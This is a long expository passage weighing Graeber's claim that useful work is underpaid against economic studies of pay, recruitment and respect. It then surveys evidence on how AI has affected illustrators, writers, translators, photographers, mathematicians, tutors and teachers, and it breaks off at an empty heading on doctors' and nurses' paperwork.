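The usual defence of low pay for teachers is that better pay would attract the wrong people. Economists have tested this idea with a government in Mexico and a charity in Uganda. In 2011 the Mexican government was hiring 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent districts. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi randomly assigned recruiting sites to advertise either 5,000 pesos a month, about $500, or 3,750. All 2,254 applicants then sat a three-hour exam that tested their intelligence, personality and commitment to public service, according to J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*.

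The higher wage drew people who had earned 22 percent more in their last job and who scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the intelligence test. They were also slightly more committed to public service, by 0.09 standard deviations, and showed more compassion and a stronger belief in social justice. The higher wage raised the share who accepted a job offer from about 43 to 58 percent. Every ten kilometres of distance from home lowered acceptance by 2.7 percentage points at the low wage, but distance hardly mattered at the high wage.

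The exam may overstate compassion in the better-paid group, because applicants have more reason to sound compassionate when the job pays more. J-PAL notes that the researchers did not study how well people worked once hired. Still, nothing in the results suggests that higher pay drove dedicated applicants away.

Erika Deserranno's 2019 study in Uganda is the best evidence on the other side. BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting people to promote health in their villages, a new kind of job whose earnings were uncertain. Deserranno varied the earnings mentioned in the advertisements. Villages where the advertised earnings were higher had more applicants and filled more posts. But the people who most wanted to help were less likely to apply there, apparently because they took higher pay as a sign that the job did less for the community. The most socially motivated recruits stayed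 longer and performed better, so BRAC lost some good candidates by advertising high earnings.

The two results are compatible if high pay deters dedicated people mainly when they don't know what a job is for. Mexicans who applied to be government development agents could tell that the job was public service, while Ugandan villagers had to guess whether a health promoter was more like a nurse or a saleswoman, and the earnings were a clue. Nursing and teaching are familiar jobs, so the Mexican result is probably the better guide to them. It also agrees with Graeber's remark about doctors, whose high pay doesn't make people doubt their dedication.

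In *Strengthening State Capabilities*, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi also found that a 10 percent higher wage brought in about 20 percent more workers in Mexico. The government could therefore have filled its posts by paying more, and an employer in that position has some power to pay less than the work is worth. This counts in favour of ordinary economics, because an employer can use that power without any beliefs about virtue.

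### Pay and respect

If the public really thinks that useful work is its own reward, it might at least respect the people who do it. The economist Benjamin Enke tested whether it does in *Market Prices as a Moral Currency* (2026). He had 210 people rate from 0 to 100 how much respect people in various occupations deserve for their work, and another 209 rate how much the work contributes to society. Together, the surveys covered 259 American occupations.

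Occupations with higher incomes got more respect (a correlation of 0.31). Respect was much more closely correlated with perceived contribution (0.81), even though different people gave the two ratings. Perceived contribution also rose with income (0.26). An occupation that paid twice as much as another tended to get about 6 more points of respect, but only about 2 more if people thought the two contributed equally. So people respect well-paid workers mostly because they think well-paid workers do more good.

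This contradicts Graeber's belief that people know pay is inversely related to social contribution and think it right. Enke's respondents thought better-paid occupations contribute somewhat more. But the correlation of 0.31 is modest, and income accounts for only about a tenth of the differences in respect. Occupations rated highly on both scales included nurses, firefighters, paramedics and aircraft mechanics, while those near the bottom included telemarketers, actuaries and bill collectors. These closely resemble the lists in Graeber's 2013 essay. The respondents would have agreed with him about who is useful, and they admired useful people more than moral envy would lead one to expect.

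#### Judging work by its price

Enke attributes the effect of income on these judgements to *value uncertainty*, meaning that people find it hard to put different kinds of work on one scale. They might struggle, for example, to compare a drawing for a new bridge with a three-point rise in fifty children's maths scores. Salaries are all in dollars, so people compare those instead.

He tested this by showing 1,258 people an example salary for each of 30 occupations, randomly chosen from near the bottom, middle or top of that occupation's actual range. Showing a high salary rather than a low one raised perceived contribution by 2.55 points out of 100 in occupations whose work people found hard to judge, and by 1.34 points in those that were easier to judge. People found the work of barbers, nurses, paramedics and childcare workers easy to judge. They found the work of actuaries, materials engineers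 and chemical technicians hard to judge, partly because these workers are far from the final customer.

Both effects are small. Respondents were also reacting to one nurse earning more than another, which may only suggest that she is more experienced, so the results can't show what would happen if all nurses got a pay rise. High-income respondents reacted most to the salaries, which fits Graeber's hunch that class has something to do with how people rank work.

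Enke then built a small economy where he could control how hard the work was to judge. Three participants played farmers who needed water, soil and fertiliser to grow a crop. Each could produce only one of these, by doing a tedious computer task such as moving sliders or tracking a dot, and had to buy the other two in a market. A fourth participant saw what each farmer had done and earned, divided 100 points among them according to their contributions, and wrote each a message.

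These judges gave more points to farmers who had earned more for the same amount of work. Doubling a farmer's earnings added about 7 points. Other judges could compare the work more easily, either because all three farmers did the same task or because the screen showed how long each task usually took. They added only about 4 points when earnings doubled, and gave the amount of work about 80 percent more weight. The price of water only moves money between farmers and doesn't increase the harvest, so someone judging purely by the harvest should have ignored it. Making the work easier to compare halved the influence of price but didn't remove it.

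#### When the inverse relation appears

Enke's model shows what this does to wages. In it, a worker's real contribution is the wage plus any good that nobody pays for. The public sees the wage but has only a blurred impression of the total, so it combines the two:

perceived contribution = k × wage + (1 − k) × impression of the real contribution

The weight *k* is near 0 when people can judge the work well and near 1 when they can't judge it at all. Suppose a nursery teacher earns £24,000 and does another £20,000 worth of good that nobody pays for, while an insurance clerk earns £30,000 and does no unpaid good. If *k* is 0, people on average see the teacher's contribution as £44,000 and the clerk's as £30,000. If *k* is 1, they see £24,000 and £30,000. They think more highly of the clerk whenever *k* is above 0.7.

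Workers in the model want recognition as well as money, and will take a lower wage in a job that others admire. This is the compensating differential, with esteem in the place of enjoyment. It pushes pay down in admired jobs, while the public's habit of judging by salary pushes admiration up in well-paid jobs. Across occupations, pay and perceived contribution move in opposite directions only if

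(1 − s) × r × V × (1 − k) > s² × A

*V* measures how much jobs differ in the good they do that nobody pays for, and *A* measures how much they differ in what the market will pay for. The weight that workers put on recognition compared with money is *r*. The share of a productivity gap between two jobs that would remain in their wages after people had moved towards the better one, if nobody cared about recognition, is *s*. If *s* and *r* are both 0.5, *A* is 1 and *V* is 4, the left side is 1 − *k* and the right side is 0.25, so pay falls as perceived contribution rises whenever *k* is below 0.75. If *V* were only 1, the left side could never exceed 0.25, so pay would not fall as perceived contribution rose, however clearly people saw the work.

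So Enke's model can produce Graeber's pattern, but only where jobs differ a lot in their unpaid benefits and people can see those benefits. Admired workers in the model accept less pay because they like the admiration, which is the economists' explanation, and not because anyone thinks they *deserve* less. Enke's surveys suggest that these conditions don't hold for the American public as a whole, since pay and perceived contribution rise together.

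Graeber and Enke can still both be right, because they asked about different things. Enke asked people how much they respect an occupation and how much they think it contributes, but not what it should pay. Someone can give nurses 90 out of 100 for respect and still think £30,000 is plenty for a person with a rewarding job. People in the experiments on passion and heroes did something similar. Graeber's rule was also about how much good a job actually does, while the correlation of 0.26 is based on how much good people think it does.

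Enke's findings are fairly encouraging for carers in that low pay may not greatly reduce the respect they get. People can easily picture what nurses and childcare workers do, so pay has relatively little effect on how much others think they contribute. Workers whose contribution is harder to see, including many researchers, may depend more on their salaries for recognition. Creative work doesn't automatically earn respect, as the low scores of fashion designers show.

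Enke's respondents took high pay as a sign that a job did more good, whereas Deserranno's, in Uganda, took it as a sign that the job did less. Perhaps people choosing a job to help their neighbours interpret a salary differently from people rating strangers' jobs. If so, the same pay rise could improve an occupation's public standing but make it less attractive to its keenest recruits.

### Telling Graeber's explanation from competition

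A lasting shortage may not separate the two explanations, because hospitals with little competition for staff, or with fixed budgets, can leave posts empty for reasons unrelated to virtue. Better tests would change either the number of willing workers or other people's beliefs about them, while holding the other factor constant.

| What changes | If competition keeps pay low | If belief keeps pay low |
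|---|---|---|
| More people want the job, and opinions about it stay the same | Pay falls | Pay hardly moves |
| Outsiders think the job is rewarding, but the people who do it dislike it | Pay has to rise to fill the posts | Pay stays low and posts stay empty |
| The public learns that the job is miserable, which its workers already knew | Pay stays where it is | Pay rises |
| Candidates can ask for more without seeming greedy | They ask for the same low pay | They ask for more |

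Nobody has run all of these tests. Hussain and colleagues come closest to the last one, and their results suggest that belief is part of the explanation. The experiments by Kim and colleagues would be more informative if some participants read that the passionate artist had three better offers elsewhere. Participants who accepted the unpaid weekend because they thought he would volunteer should then change their minds, while those who accepted it because they thought his work was its own reward should not.

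Care homes are a promising place to look for the mismatch between how outsiders and workers see a job. Relatives and politicians praise the work as a calling, while many workers leave within a year because it is exhausting. If competition alone set pay, such high turnover would push wages up unless care homes could easily find replacements or had no money to offer. They often can find replacements because the work requires few qualifications, and in many countries the state pays for much of the care and limits what homes can spend. To test Graeber's theory here, a researcher would first have to find out what the state's limits would be if voters thought less about the calling and more about the work.

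Pay in American schools counts against Graeber's claim that resentment keeps teachers' wages low. Resentment should lower pay most in public schools, where voters and their representatives control the budgets. Private schools answer to parents who have chosen them, yet they pay teachers considerably less on average. Their teachers often have fewer qualifications and no union, but many also accept lower pay in exchange for smaller classes and easier pupils, as the competition account would predict.

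## What AI has done to creative work

Writers, illustrators and translators were among the first to compete with AI for work. The first popular image generators appeared in the summer of 2022 and ChatGPT that November, and by 2026 AI could produce novels, songs and realistic pictures at almost no cost. Creative work therefore provides the earliest evidence on the argument's last step, that automation destroys something wages don't measure.

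Even perfect wage data could fail to show most of the loss. In the earlier example, a thousand people could work as illustrators, and publishers hired the keenest 250 at 25,000 a year. Suppose AI eliminates a fifth of the posts. The 200 keenest people all value the work at 16,000 or more, so publishers can cut the wage by 4 percent, to 24,000. Total worker surplus falls by 36 percent, from 625,000 to 400,000. Most of that loss is the 200,000 in pay that the remaining illustrators lose and the publishers gain. The 50 who left lose only 25,000 in total, because they were the least keen. Real clients don't drop the least keen illustrators first, so some people who love the work lose it altogether.

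### Freelance websites

Clients on freelance websites can react to a new technology within weeks because they hire for one small job at a time. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of freelancers in Bangladesh, cites measurements by Demirci and colleagues (2025). Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, job posts for writing and coding that AI could do had fallen by 21 percent relative to posts for work that needs more manual effort. Posts for image creation fell by 17 percent after image generators arrived. Comparing one kind of post with another removes the effect of anything that hit the whole website, such as a weak economy. But if clients moved some of their money from writing to manual jobs, the comparison counts that change twice and overstates the fall.

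Freelancers' earnings seem to have fallen by much less than the number of job posts. After ChatGPT came out, freelance writers whose work was exposed to AI got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5 percent less, according to *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research. Some may have found other work on the same website. The lost posts may also have been for small jobs, since posts for short jobs fell the most, according to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025). Translators did worse, completing fewer jobs and earning less. In both writing and translation, demand fell faster than the number of freelancers, so more people competed for each job.

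Top-rated freelancers in occupations exposed to AI fared no better than the rest and may have fared worst, according to research cited in *From Producing to Validating* (2026). Sherwin Rosen's theory of superstars, which might suggest that they would do better, holds when the best performer costs customers little more than the rest. Once a machine can write a passable product description for nothing, a client may stop caring who writes the best one. Clients are also less likely to be attached to a particular copywriter, even one with a five-star rating, than readers are to a famous novelist.

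AI image generators can reduce an artist's audience as well as her income. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied artists already on Pixiv, a website for drawings in the style of Japanese comics and animation, who didn't adopt AI as their main tool. After a prominent image generator launched, illustrators posted significantly less and their pictures received fewer bookmarks, which the study used to measure viewers' attention. Artists who drew characters that AI users also favoured, such as Pokémon, cut back the most. Many illustrators then avoided the tags used for AI pictures and drew a wider range of characters. Comic artists were less affected, apparently because a comic has to keep the same style from one panel to the next and AI was bad at that, though this may change.

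Those bookmarks are a form of recognition that wage statistics don't measure. The study can't show how much the illustrators minded, since someone who posts less may be disheartened or may have moved to another website.

### Official figures

American government data show no collapse in artists' pay up to 2024. In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, the economist Christos Makridis scores artistic occupations by the share of their tasks that a language model could plausibly do or help with. The scores are about 0.70 for composers and music directors, 0.54 for animators and special effects artists, 0.18 for actors and 0.04 for dancers. Between 2017 and 2024, earnings in the more exposed occupations moved much like earnings in the others, whereas they should have fallen behind if AI were pushing pay down. Some highly exposed occupations added jobs more slowly in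 2023, but the differences were modest.

Those figures cover employees, but many artists are freelancers. Census data, which include freelancers, show that artists in exposed occupations earned slightly more in 2023, but the gain faded in 2024. Their total hours rose from 2022 and stayed high. If their earnings hardly changed while they worked longer, they were probably earning less per hour by the end of the period.

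The method also can't detect anything that hurt all artists, because it compares them with one another. It scores occupations by their exposure to language models, so it is less informative about illustrators than about writers. Models have also improved a great deal since 2024.

Job counts through the summer of 2026 look much worse. Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, reports that American creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Film and television lost more than 100,000, nearly a third of its jobs, and written publishing lost more than 70,000. Only the recessions of 2001 and 2008 brought comparable losses, and there was no recession this time.

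Politano thinks the clearest sign of AI's influence is that every digital part of the industry is shrinking while live entertainment grows. He also names other causes, including Hollywood mergers, studios moving production abroad and audiences switching to social media. Newspapers and magazines have been cutting jobs for decades, and Hollywood had two long strikes in 2023. Film companies also employ accountants and drivers as well as artists. Nobody knows how many of the 200,000 jobs would have survived without AI, though some probably would have.

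Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) argues for optimism because American job posts for creative professionals rose between two counts six months apart, and more of them asked for AI skills. But Adobe sells AI tools to designers, and six months is too short to separate a trend from the usual ups and downs of hiring. Job posts can also rise while employment falls, if staff leave more often.

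### What creators report

When artists' associations survey their members, the results are gloomier than most of the statistics. The Association of Illustrators surveyed 549 British illustrators in 2026. According to *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026), 46 percent had lost work because a client chose AI instead, up from the year before. More than half said their income had fallen over the previous twelve months, though AI may not be the reason.

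Illustrators have also kept jobs that changed for the worse. More than 60 percent had received a brief or reference images that a client had made with AI, and 36 percent had taken a commission to copy an AI-made picture. Pay statistics count a commission to copy a picture the same as a commission to draw a new one, even though the illustrator has lost the part of the job that she probably took it for.

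*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 artists, about three-quarters of whom made their living mainly from art. About 90 percent said AI had reduced their opportunities to earn, but only 54 percent said it had cut their actual income, and 43 percent reported no effect. A few had gained. One printmaker said the spread of AI art "just brought me more customers" who wanted handmade things.

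Jiang and colleagues recruited most participants through their social networks and told them in the invitation that the survey was about AI's effects on their work. They acknowledge that people with strong, negative views were more likely to answer. Since 99 percent of respondents disliked generative AI, the 54 percent is best read as the share among artists who dislike AI, not among artists in general.

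Among photographers, reported losses from AI can differ greatly from measured ones. In a 2026 survey by Britain's Association of Photographers, 58 percent of about 600 respondents said they had lost work to AI. That share was unchanged from 2025, but the average reported loss rose from about £14,400 to £34,900, according to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* (2026). But PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that respondents' income rose by 10 percent over the year.

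Suppose a photographer's income rose from £40,000 to £44,000. If AI also cost her £34,900, she would have earned £78,900 without it, almost twice as much as the year before. Some photographers may have been on course for that, but it is implausible for the average one. Many respondents were probably counting commissions they had only hoped for. Some photographers may also have had the gains while others had the losses, and those who had already given up wouldn't have answered, which would make the true loss larger than the survey's figure.

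Among freelance writers surveyed in the summer of 2025, nearly half said AI had reduced demand for their work, and about three-quarters expected it to reduce their opportunities, according to Publishers Weekly (2025). But 21 percent of advanced AI users said demand had risen. Using AI may have helped them, or they may already have been popular with clients.

Novelists show the same gap. Clementine Collett surveyed 258 published British novelists between February and May 2025 for the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*. She found that 39 percent said AI had already reduced their income, 85 percent expected it to do so in future, and 51 percent thought it was likely to replace their work entirely. Only the 39 percent figure describes something that has already happened, and it relies on the novelists' own judgement of the cause.

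The loss they describe is mostly of the other work that supports novelists. Collett notes that most authors can't live on their books and depend on copywriting or translation, which AI is taking away. The median British author earned £7,000 from writing in 2022. Pierre-Michel Menger found decades ago that artists tend to hold several jobs, and in this case the dull job pays for the interesting one. Automating product descriptions removes tedious work, but it also removes the income that some writers relied on to write their next novel.

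Evidence on musicians is thin. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* describes a report on more than 10,000 British creators, including musicians, that found cancelled commissions and disappearing jobs. Organisations that represent creators produced the report partly to persuade the government to act, so it is a weak guide to how common these losses are. Composers have the highest exposure score among the arts that Makridis lists, but no fall in their earnings had shown up by 2024. One reason may be that musicians already earned little from recordings. As Politano recounts, piracy and then streaming pushed down the price of recorded music long before AI, and musicians came to rely more on concerts, which AI can't easily perform.

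### Translators

Among creative workers, translators have probably moved furthest towards correcting AI's work instead of producing their own. Four Chinese translators described their careers in *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), a feature on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). In 2017 good written translation paid 350 to 500 yuan per thousand characters. By 2026 the usual rate was 150 to 200 yuan or less, and some agencies offered 30 or 40. Many agencies now have AI write a first draft and pay a person less to correct it, although correcting takes nearly as much work as translating.

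Beginners suffer most, because AI has taken the simple, low-paid jobs they used to learn on, and they can't get the experience that clients demand for difficult ones. Anna, who runs a translation company, has done better. She specialised in medical work and regards AI as a useful tool. She charges up to 8,000 yuan a day for interpreting, compared with 3,500 in 2017. Tianyi, a gifted interpreter, took a job in another field and regrets giving up her ambition because of the industry's decline.

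Four people are too few to represent a profession, and the pandemic and foreign firms' retreat from China had already hurt translation. The industry's own figures are less alarming. 樊 (2026), in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*, reports from the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily that China had about 6.87 million translators and that the number was growing by 0.9 percent a year. The industry's output fell in 2025, but the output figure leaves out technology companies that sell AI translation.

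The number of translators doesn't show how their work has changed. Machines alone handle nearly 30 percent of the work that translation companies deliver, and people correct a machine's draft in another 40 percent or so. If those shares are right, most of the work no longer involves a person translating from the original. A translator who loved finding the right phrase may have lost most of her reason for wanting the job, even though her title is the same.

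### Motivation, satisfaction and the tasks people would hand over

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran four online experiments with 3,562 people for *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human’s intrinsic motivation*. Participants did ordinary professional writing, such as a Facebook post or an email, with or without AI, and some then did a different task alone. AI improved the work. But when people went from working with AI to working alone, their *intrinsic motivation* (wanting to do a task for its own sake) fell by 11 percent and their boredom rose by 20 percent, according to Fortune (2025).

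The drop came after people stopped having AI's help, so it doesn't show that working with AI is dull. The easy first task may just have made the second seem more tedious by comparison. Few people feel a calling to write Facebook posts, so the result applies better to office workers than to poets. Still, it suggests that people who use AI for part of a creative job may come to find the rest a chore.

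Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, studied something closer to real creative work. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone and another the next day with ChatGPT 3.5. Each student was randomly assigned one of three ways of working with the AI. In the first, the AI produced the ideas, outline, draft and edits, and the student could only accept or reject them. In the second, the student provided the ideas and outline and the AI did the rest. In the third, the student and the AI worked together throughout.

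All three arrangements took roughly a third less time than writing alone. Students who could only approve the AI's work were the least satisfied. Their stories also scored 0.43 points lower on a seven-point scale than those of students who collaborated throughout, after Hosanagar and Ahn adjusted for first-day differences. Students who came up with the ideas and outline and left the drafting to the AI were more satisfied than those who could only approve, even though the AI wrote most of the words.

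What Karl Groos called the pleasure at being the cause may explain this, since a student who can only say yes or no causes very little. The experiment also suggests that people enjoy deciding what a story will be more than typing it, at least when they are students writing for course credit. Most had little experience as writers, and a novelist who cares deeply about her sentences might feel differently. ChatGPT 3.5 was also weak by 2026 standards. A better model would probably write better stories on its own, which would remove the loss of quality and give employers more reason to choose the arrangement that people like least.

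Some evidence is more favourable to AI. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* also cites an experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023), in which ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by 40 percent and improved the results by 18 percent. Participants who used it were also more satisfied with their jobs. The tasks were mostly routine documents, like press releases, where the writer had little creative work to lose.

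People in creative jobs make a similar distinction when asked which tasks they would like to hand over. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao and colleagues at Stanford (2025) asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about their tasks. On balance, workers favoured automating 46 percent of the tasks, most often to free up time for more important work. In arts, design and media, the share was only about 17 percent.

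Almost all of Collett's novelists (97 percent) were extremely negative about AI writing a whole novel, and 87 percent were extremely negative about it writing even short sections. Fewer felt that way about using it for editing (43 percent) or looking up facts (30 percent). A third used AI, mainly for tasks they didn't think of as creative. The historical novelist Stephen May worried that AI would remove the "friction" and "pain" of writing a first draft, which he thinks a good book needs.

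People's preferences about AI matter less when someone else decides whether they use it. Jiang and colleagues surveyed visual artists and found that 85 percent never used generative AI in their work. Freelancers could often refuse it, sometimes by choosing clients who also disliked it. Employees of large companies described pressure from managers, and one recalled a boss saying that people who wanted a future there had to embrace AI. Some artists had also started recording themselves at work to prove that a picture was their own. This takes time, and it shows that artists can lose credit because of AI even for work made without it.

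Other creators like working with AI. Of 291 fiction authors in the survey that Publishers Weekly reported, 42 percent used it at least sometimes. Of those, 87 percent said it made them more productive and 60 percent said it improved their writing. They had chosen to use it, and authors who tried it and hated it had presumably stopped, so these figures would leave them out. Makridis found that American artists were more likely than other workers to use AI to come up with ideas, and the student experiment suggests they can enjoy this if they stay involved.

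*Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it* (May, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,033 creative workers by Envato, which sells templates and stock images. Some 58 percent used AI every day, but only about one in four had gained financially. If most designers can work faster, competition lowers their prices, so the saving goes to clients. More than half didn't tell clients they used AI, perhaps because they expected less pay or respect if they did.

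### Mathematicians

Pure mathematicians face a harder version of the problem, since AI is now better than they are at the task their profession values most. András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, places their subject on the border between science and art, and writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that people developed large parts of it because they found it beautiful. Like poets, then, many mathematicians chose the work for its own sake.

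On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million prize for each. On 6 October it released solutions to more than a hundred other problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge published a formal proof the same day, in 17 million lines of computer code (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*).

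Many mathematicians reacted to the autumn's results with grief. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, sorted his colleagues' reactions by the stages of grief in *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. A fluids researcher called the news about the equations that describe fluids "extremely depressing". A doctoral student who had been stuck on a step in a proof saw ChatGPT solve it at the first attempt, and wondered what the point of it all was. The student probably hadn't lost any pay, but had learned that nobody needed the work.

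The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the same point about himself. He doesn't expect ever again to "prove a theorem because I'm actually needed to prove it", according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). Two days after the September announcement, Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI company, told about 150 people at Berkeley that students might be graduating into a profession that would no longer exist. The audience responded with anger and many questions.

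#### Theorems and understanding

Graeber's vanishing test gives an odd result for mathematicians. If they all vanished tonight, AI systems could go on proving theorems, but nobody would understand the theorems. Many mathematicians have responded to AI with roughly this argument, saying that their real product was always human understanding and often citing a 1994 essay by the mathematician William Thurston. Peter Scholze, who won the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, refuses to use AI at all. He gives the example of a record-breaking equation that people found along with a geometric explanation of why it worked. The next two records came with the equations alone, and Buzzard quotes him as saying, "We didn't *learn* anything really".

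An advisory group of senior mathematicians took a similar position in September. It asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use, and suggested that they pay people to work out what the machines' proofs mean. If companies or governments paid for that, mathematicians might keep their jobs and a sense that the work matters.

In *Disgusted by AI?*, Zibrowius (2026), a professor in Düsseldorf, says it is a "feel-good fairy-tale" that mathematics is a profession devoted to understanding. Mathematicians, he argues, have always valued the first proof of a theorem above a better proof or a beautiful explanation. Explaining someone else's proof earned applause, but the profession's real rewards went to whoever found one first. On his account, AI companies took the culture of mathematics to its extreme rather than corrupting it.

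Bessis (2026), a mathematician who left academia to found a company, tells a story in *The fall of the theorem economy* that supports this argument. He once announced his best theorem in a remark at the bottom of a slide and never wrote out the proof. He had hoped that somebody younger would build on it, but later realised that by claiming credit for the result he had removed any reason for others to write up the proof, even though the understanding it would have provided was still missing.

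Zibrowius and the followers of Thurston can both be right. Mathematicians may value understanding most while universities and prize committees reward whoever proves a result first, partly because that is easier to check than who understands it best. Enke's experiments suggest the same difficulty in other jobs, since people rely on salaries when the work itself is hard to judge. If universities kept rewarding new theorems, most of the recognition would go to AI, and mathematicians would be left with understanding, which they say matters most but few employers have paid for.

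Some people don't think the old way of working deserves protection. Juhász admits that he fears for his job, but argues that nobody should keep problems unsolved to preserve a familiar way of working. The aim is for people to know and understand more mathematics, whoever finds it. The economist Joshua Gans was similarly unmoved by an open letter in which 25 Fields medallists objected to how AI companies were operating. Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, compares their feelings with an older loss. People used to find interesting books by browsing the library shelf near the one they wanted. Librarians worried when that stopped, but Gans hasn't set foot in a library for decades. His point is fair for readers, but it doesn't address how the change affected librarians.

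#### Who gets the credit

AI has made credit harder to assign. OpenAI's September announcement set off a dispute about authorship, and the AI's proofs also draw on techniques that people invented. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had developed an unusual trick for replacing one kind of geometric object with another. He found the trick, along with two papers that had used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two unrelated problems. He called the solutions deeply creative and said he was stunned. Having a technique reused this way is a kind of recognition, but it is unclear whether a hiring committee would count it.

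These reactions come from people who chose to write or speak in public within weeks of startling news, and nobody has yet surveyed the profession. There is no sign of an effect in the job figures yet either. American universities do most of their academic hiring once a year, over the winter, so the first hiring round to reflect the autumn's results will come in 2027.

Buzzard himself wakes up every morning excited about the future of his field, though he had more reason than most to be bitter. He had been leading an effort to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, and in September he announced that Anthropic had done it first. But he already has a permanent post. Of the three discouraged colleagues he describes, one was a doctoral student and another a postdoctoral researcher thinking of leaving. Both would normally have had to prove new theorems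 to get a job like his.

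## What AI has done to caring and teaching work

Graeber argued in 2018 that as machines took over the dreariest mechanical tasks, the remaining work would increasingly be caring, because caring consists mostly of things people would least like a machine to do. In a note, he doubted that attempts to make machine care seem normal could succeed in the long run. Forecasters broadly agreed with him about which jobs were safe from automation. An Oxford study of 702 occupations, which he cited, ranked recreational therapists as the hardest to automate and telemarketers as the easiest.

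His favourite example was the London Underground, where ticket office staff spent much of their time finding lost children and talking down drunks. Striking staff once circulated mock advice to future passengers that read, in part, "Please do not be disabled. Or poor. Or new to London." Graeber thought robots that could do this part of the job were very far away, and that most people wouldn't want them to do it. Eight years later chatbots tutor students, counsel anxious people and keep lonely ones company, so researchers have been able to test both opinions.

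### Fruit and reading lists

Graeber also thought that automation made some caring work less efficient, because people first had to turn it into a form that a computer could recognise. A robot can sort fruit into ripe, raw and rotten, which is good because the work gets boring within an hour or two. In 2018 no robot could read a dozen reading lists for history courses and decide which course was best. Graeber didn't regret this, because plenty of people would find that work interesting, and one reason to have robots sort fruit is to give people more time for choosing courses.

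Graeber thought the trouble started when a university wanted uniform measures of quality, for funding purposes, and pretended that a computer could supply them. Fruit can roll into a bin as it is, but somebody has to break a history course into units before a computer can do anything with it. He illustrated this with four diagrams. Two trace how staff create a syllabus and an exam at a university in Queensland, Australia, where all course materials have to follow one format, and the other two trace the same jobs in a traditional department. Each extra line in the Queensland diagrams is something a person has to do. He blamed the same urge to quantify for much of the paperwork nurses and teachers complain about.

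A language model can now read a dozen reading lists in any format and recommend a course to a student who likes social history and hates group work. So Graeber was wrong about what computers would be able to do, and Queensland no longer has a technical excuse for the uniform format. But the forms may stay, because administrators wanted comparable figures for handing out money and may want them still. They may even ask for more reports, now that lecturers can use a machine to write them and a machine can read any number of them.

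The model's recommendation also depends on what the student asks for, and two historians would still disagree about which course is best. Handshake AI, a company that ran a large tutoring study in 2026, met this problem when it wanted to know which AI wrote the best lesson plans. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) describe recruiting 51 expert tutors, who made 2,028 pairwise comparisons of the plans on such points as whether they covered the right concepts and divided the hour sensibly. It took a lot of human effort to turn the quality of a lesson plan into a number, much as Graeber would have predicted.

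### Tutors and teachers

The same study tested whether the AI could teach. Its 2,383 participants, mostly aged 18 to 23, took half of a practice GRE, the entrance exam for many American graduate schools. They then spent an hour with a human tutor on a video call, with an AI tutor by text, or watching unrelated videos, and took a second test. Students with an AI tutor improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or one and a half to two more correct answers out of 27. On average they gained 0.58 points less than students with a human tutor, which is too small a difference to matter. Human tutors may still have been better on the verbal questions, where Northcutt and colleagues could not show that human and AI tutoring were equivalent. The cheapest AI cost about 7 cents a session, compared with $75 for an hour with a human tutor.

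An hour of exam practice is one of the easiest parts of teaching to hand over to AI, because the student already wants to learn and the exam defines success. Teaching a class for a whole term is harder to automate. Earlier trials found that students who used ready-made chatbots often learned less, apparently because the chatbot did their thinking for them. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which teachers decided what to build. Some made tutors that asked questions and held back the answers, and others had students interview fictional business clients played by AI. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics, and randomly assigned classes to start using the tools immediately or a term later.

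Exam scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations in the analysis by student and 0.26 in the analysis by class. The larger figure would lift a student from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile. The exams were mostly on paper and supervised, so students couldn't have used the AI to answer them. Course evaluations didn't change, but in a separate survey, students who thought the AI had improved the course outnumbered those who thought it had made it worse by 16 to 1. Only 41 percent of students answered that survey, and keen students were probably more likely to respond.

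Li and colleagues also interviewed all 25 teachers who had used AI. About three-quarters described good experiences. Around a quarter noticed a change in how students sought help from people, and one said fewer students sent emails about course logistics or came to office hours. Losing the emails matters little. But one student was glad not to have to attend office hours for every "minuscule question", and small questions are often how a shy student gets to know a teacher.

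These teachers kept the most interesting part of the job, which was working out what their students needed and designing something to meet it. The trial gives little evidence about a school that buys one AI tutor for everybody and pays an assistant to supervise the room. A teacher there would be more like the students who could only accept or reject what ChatGPT had written for them.

### Doctors' notes and nurses' forms

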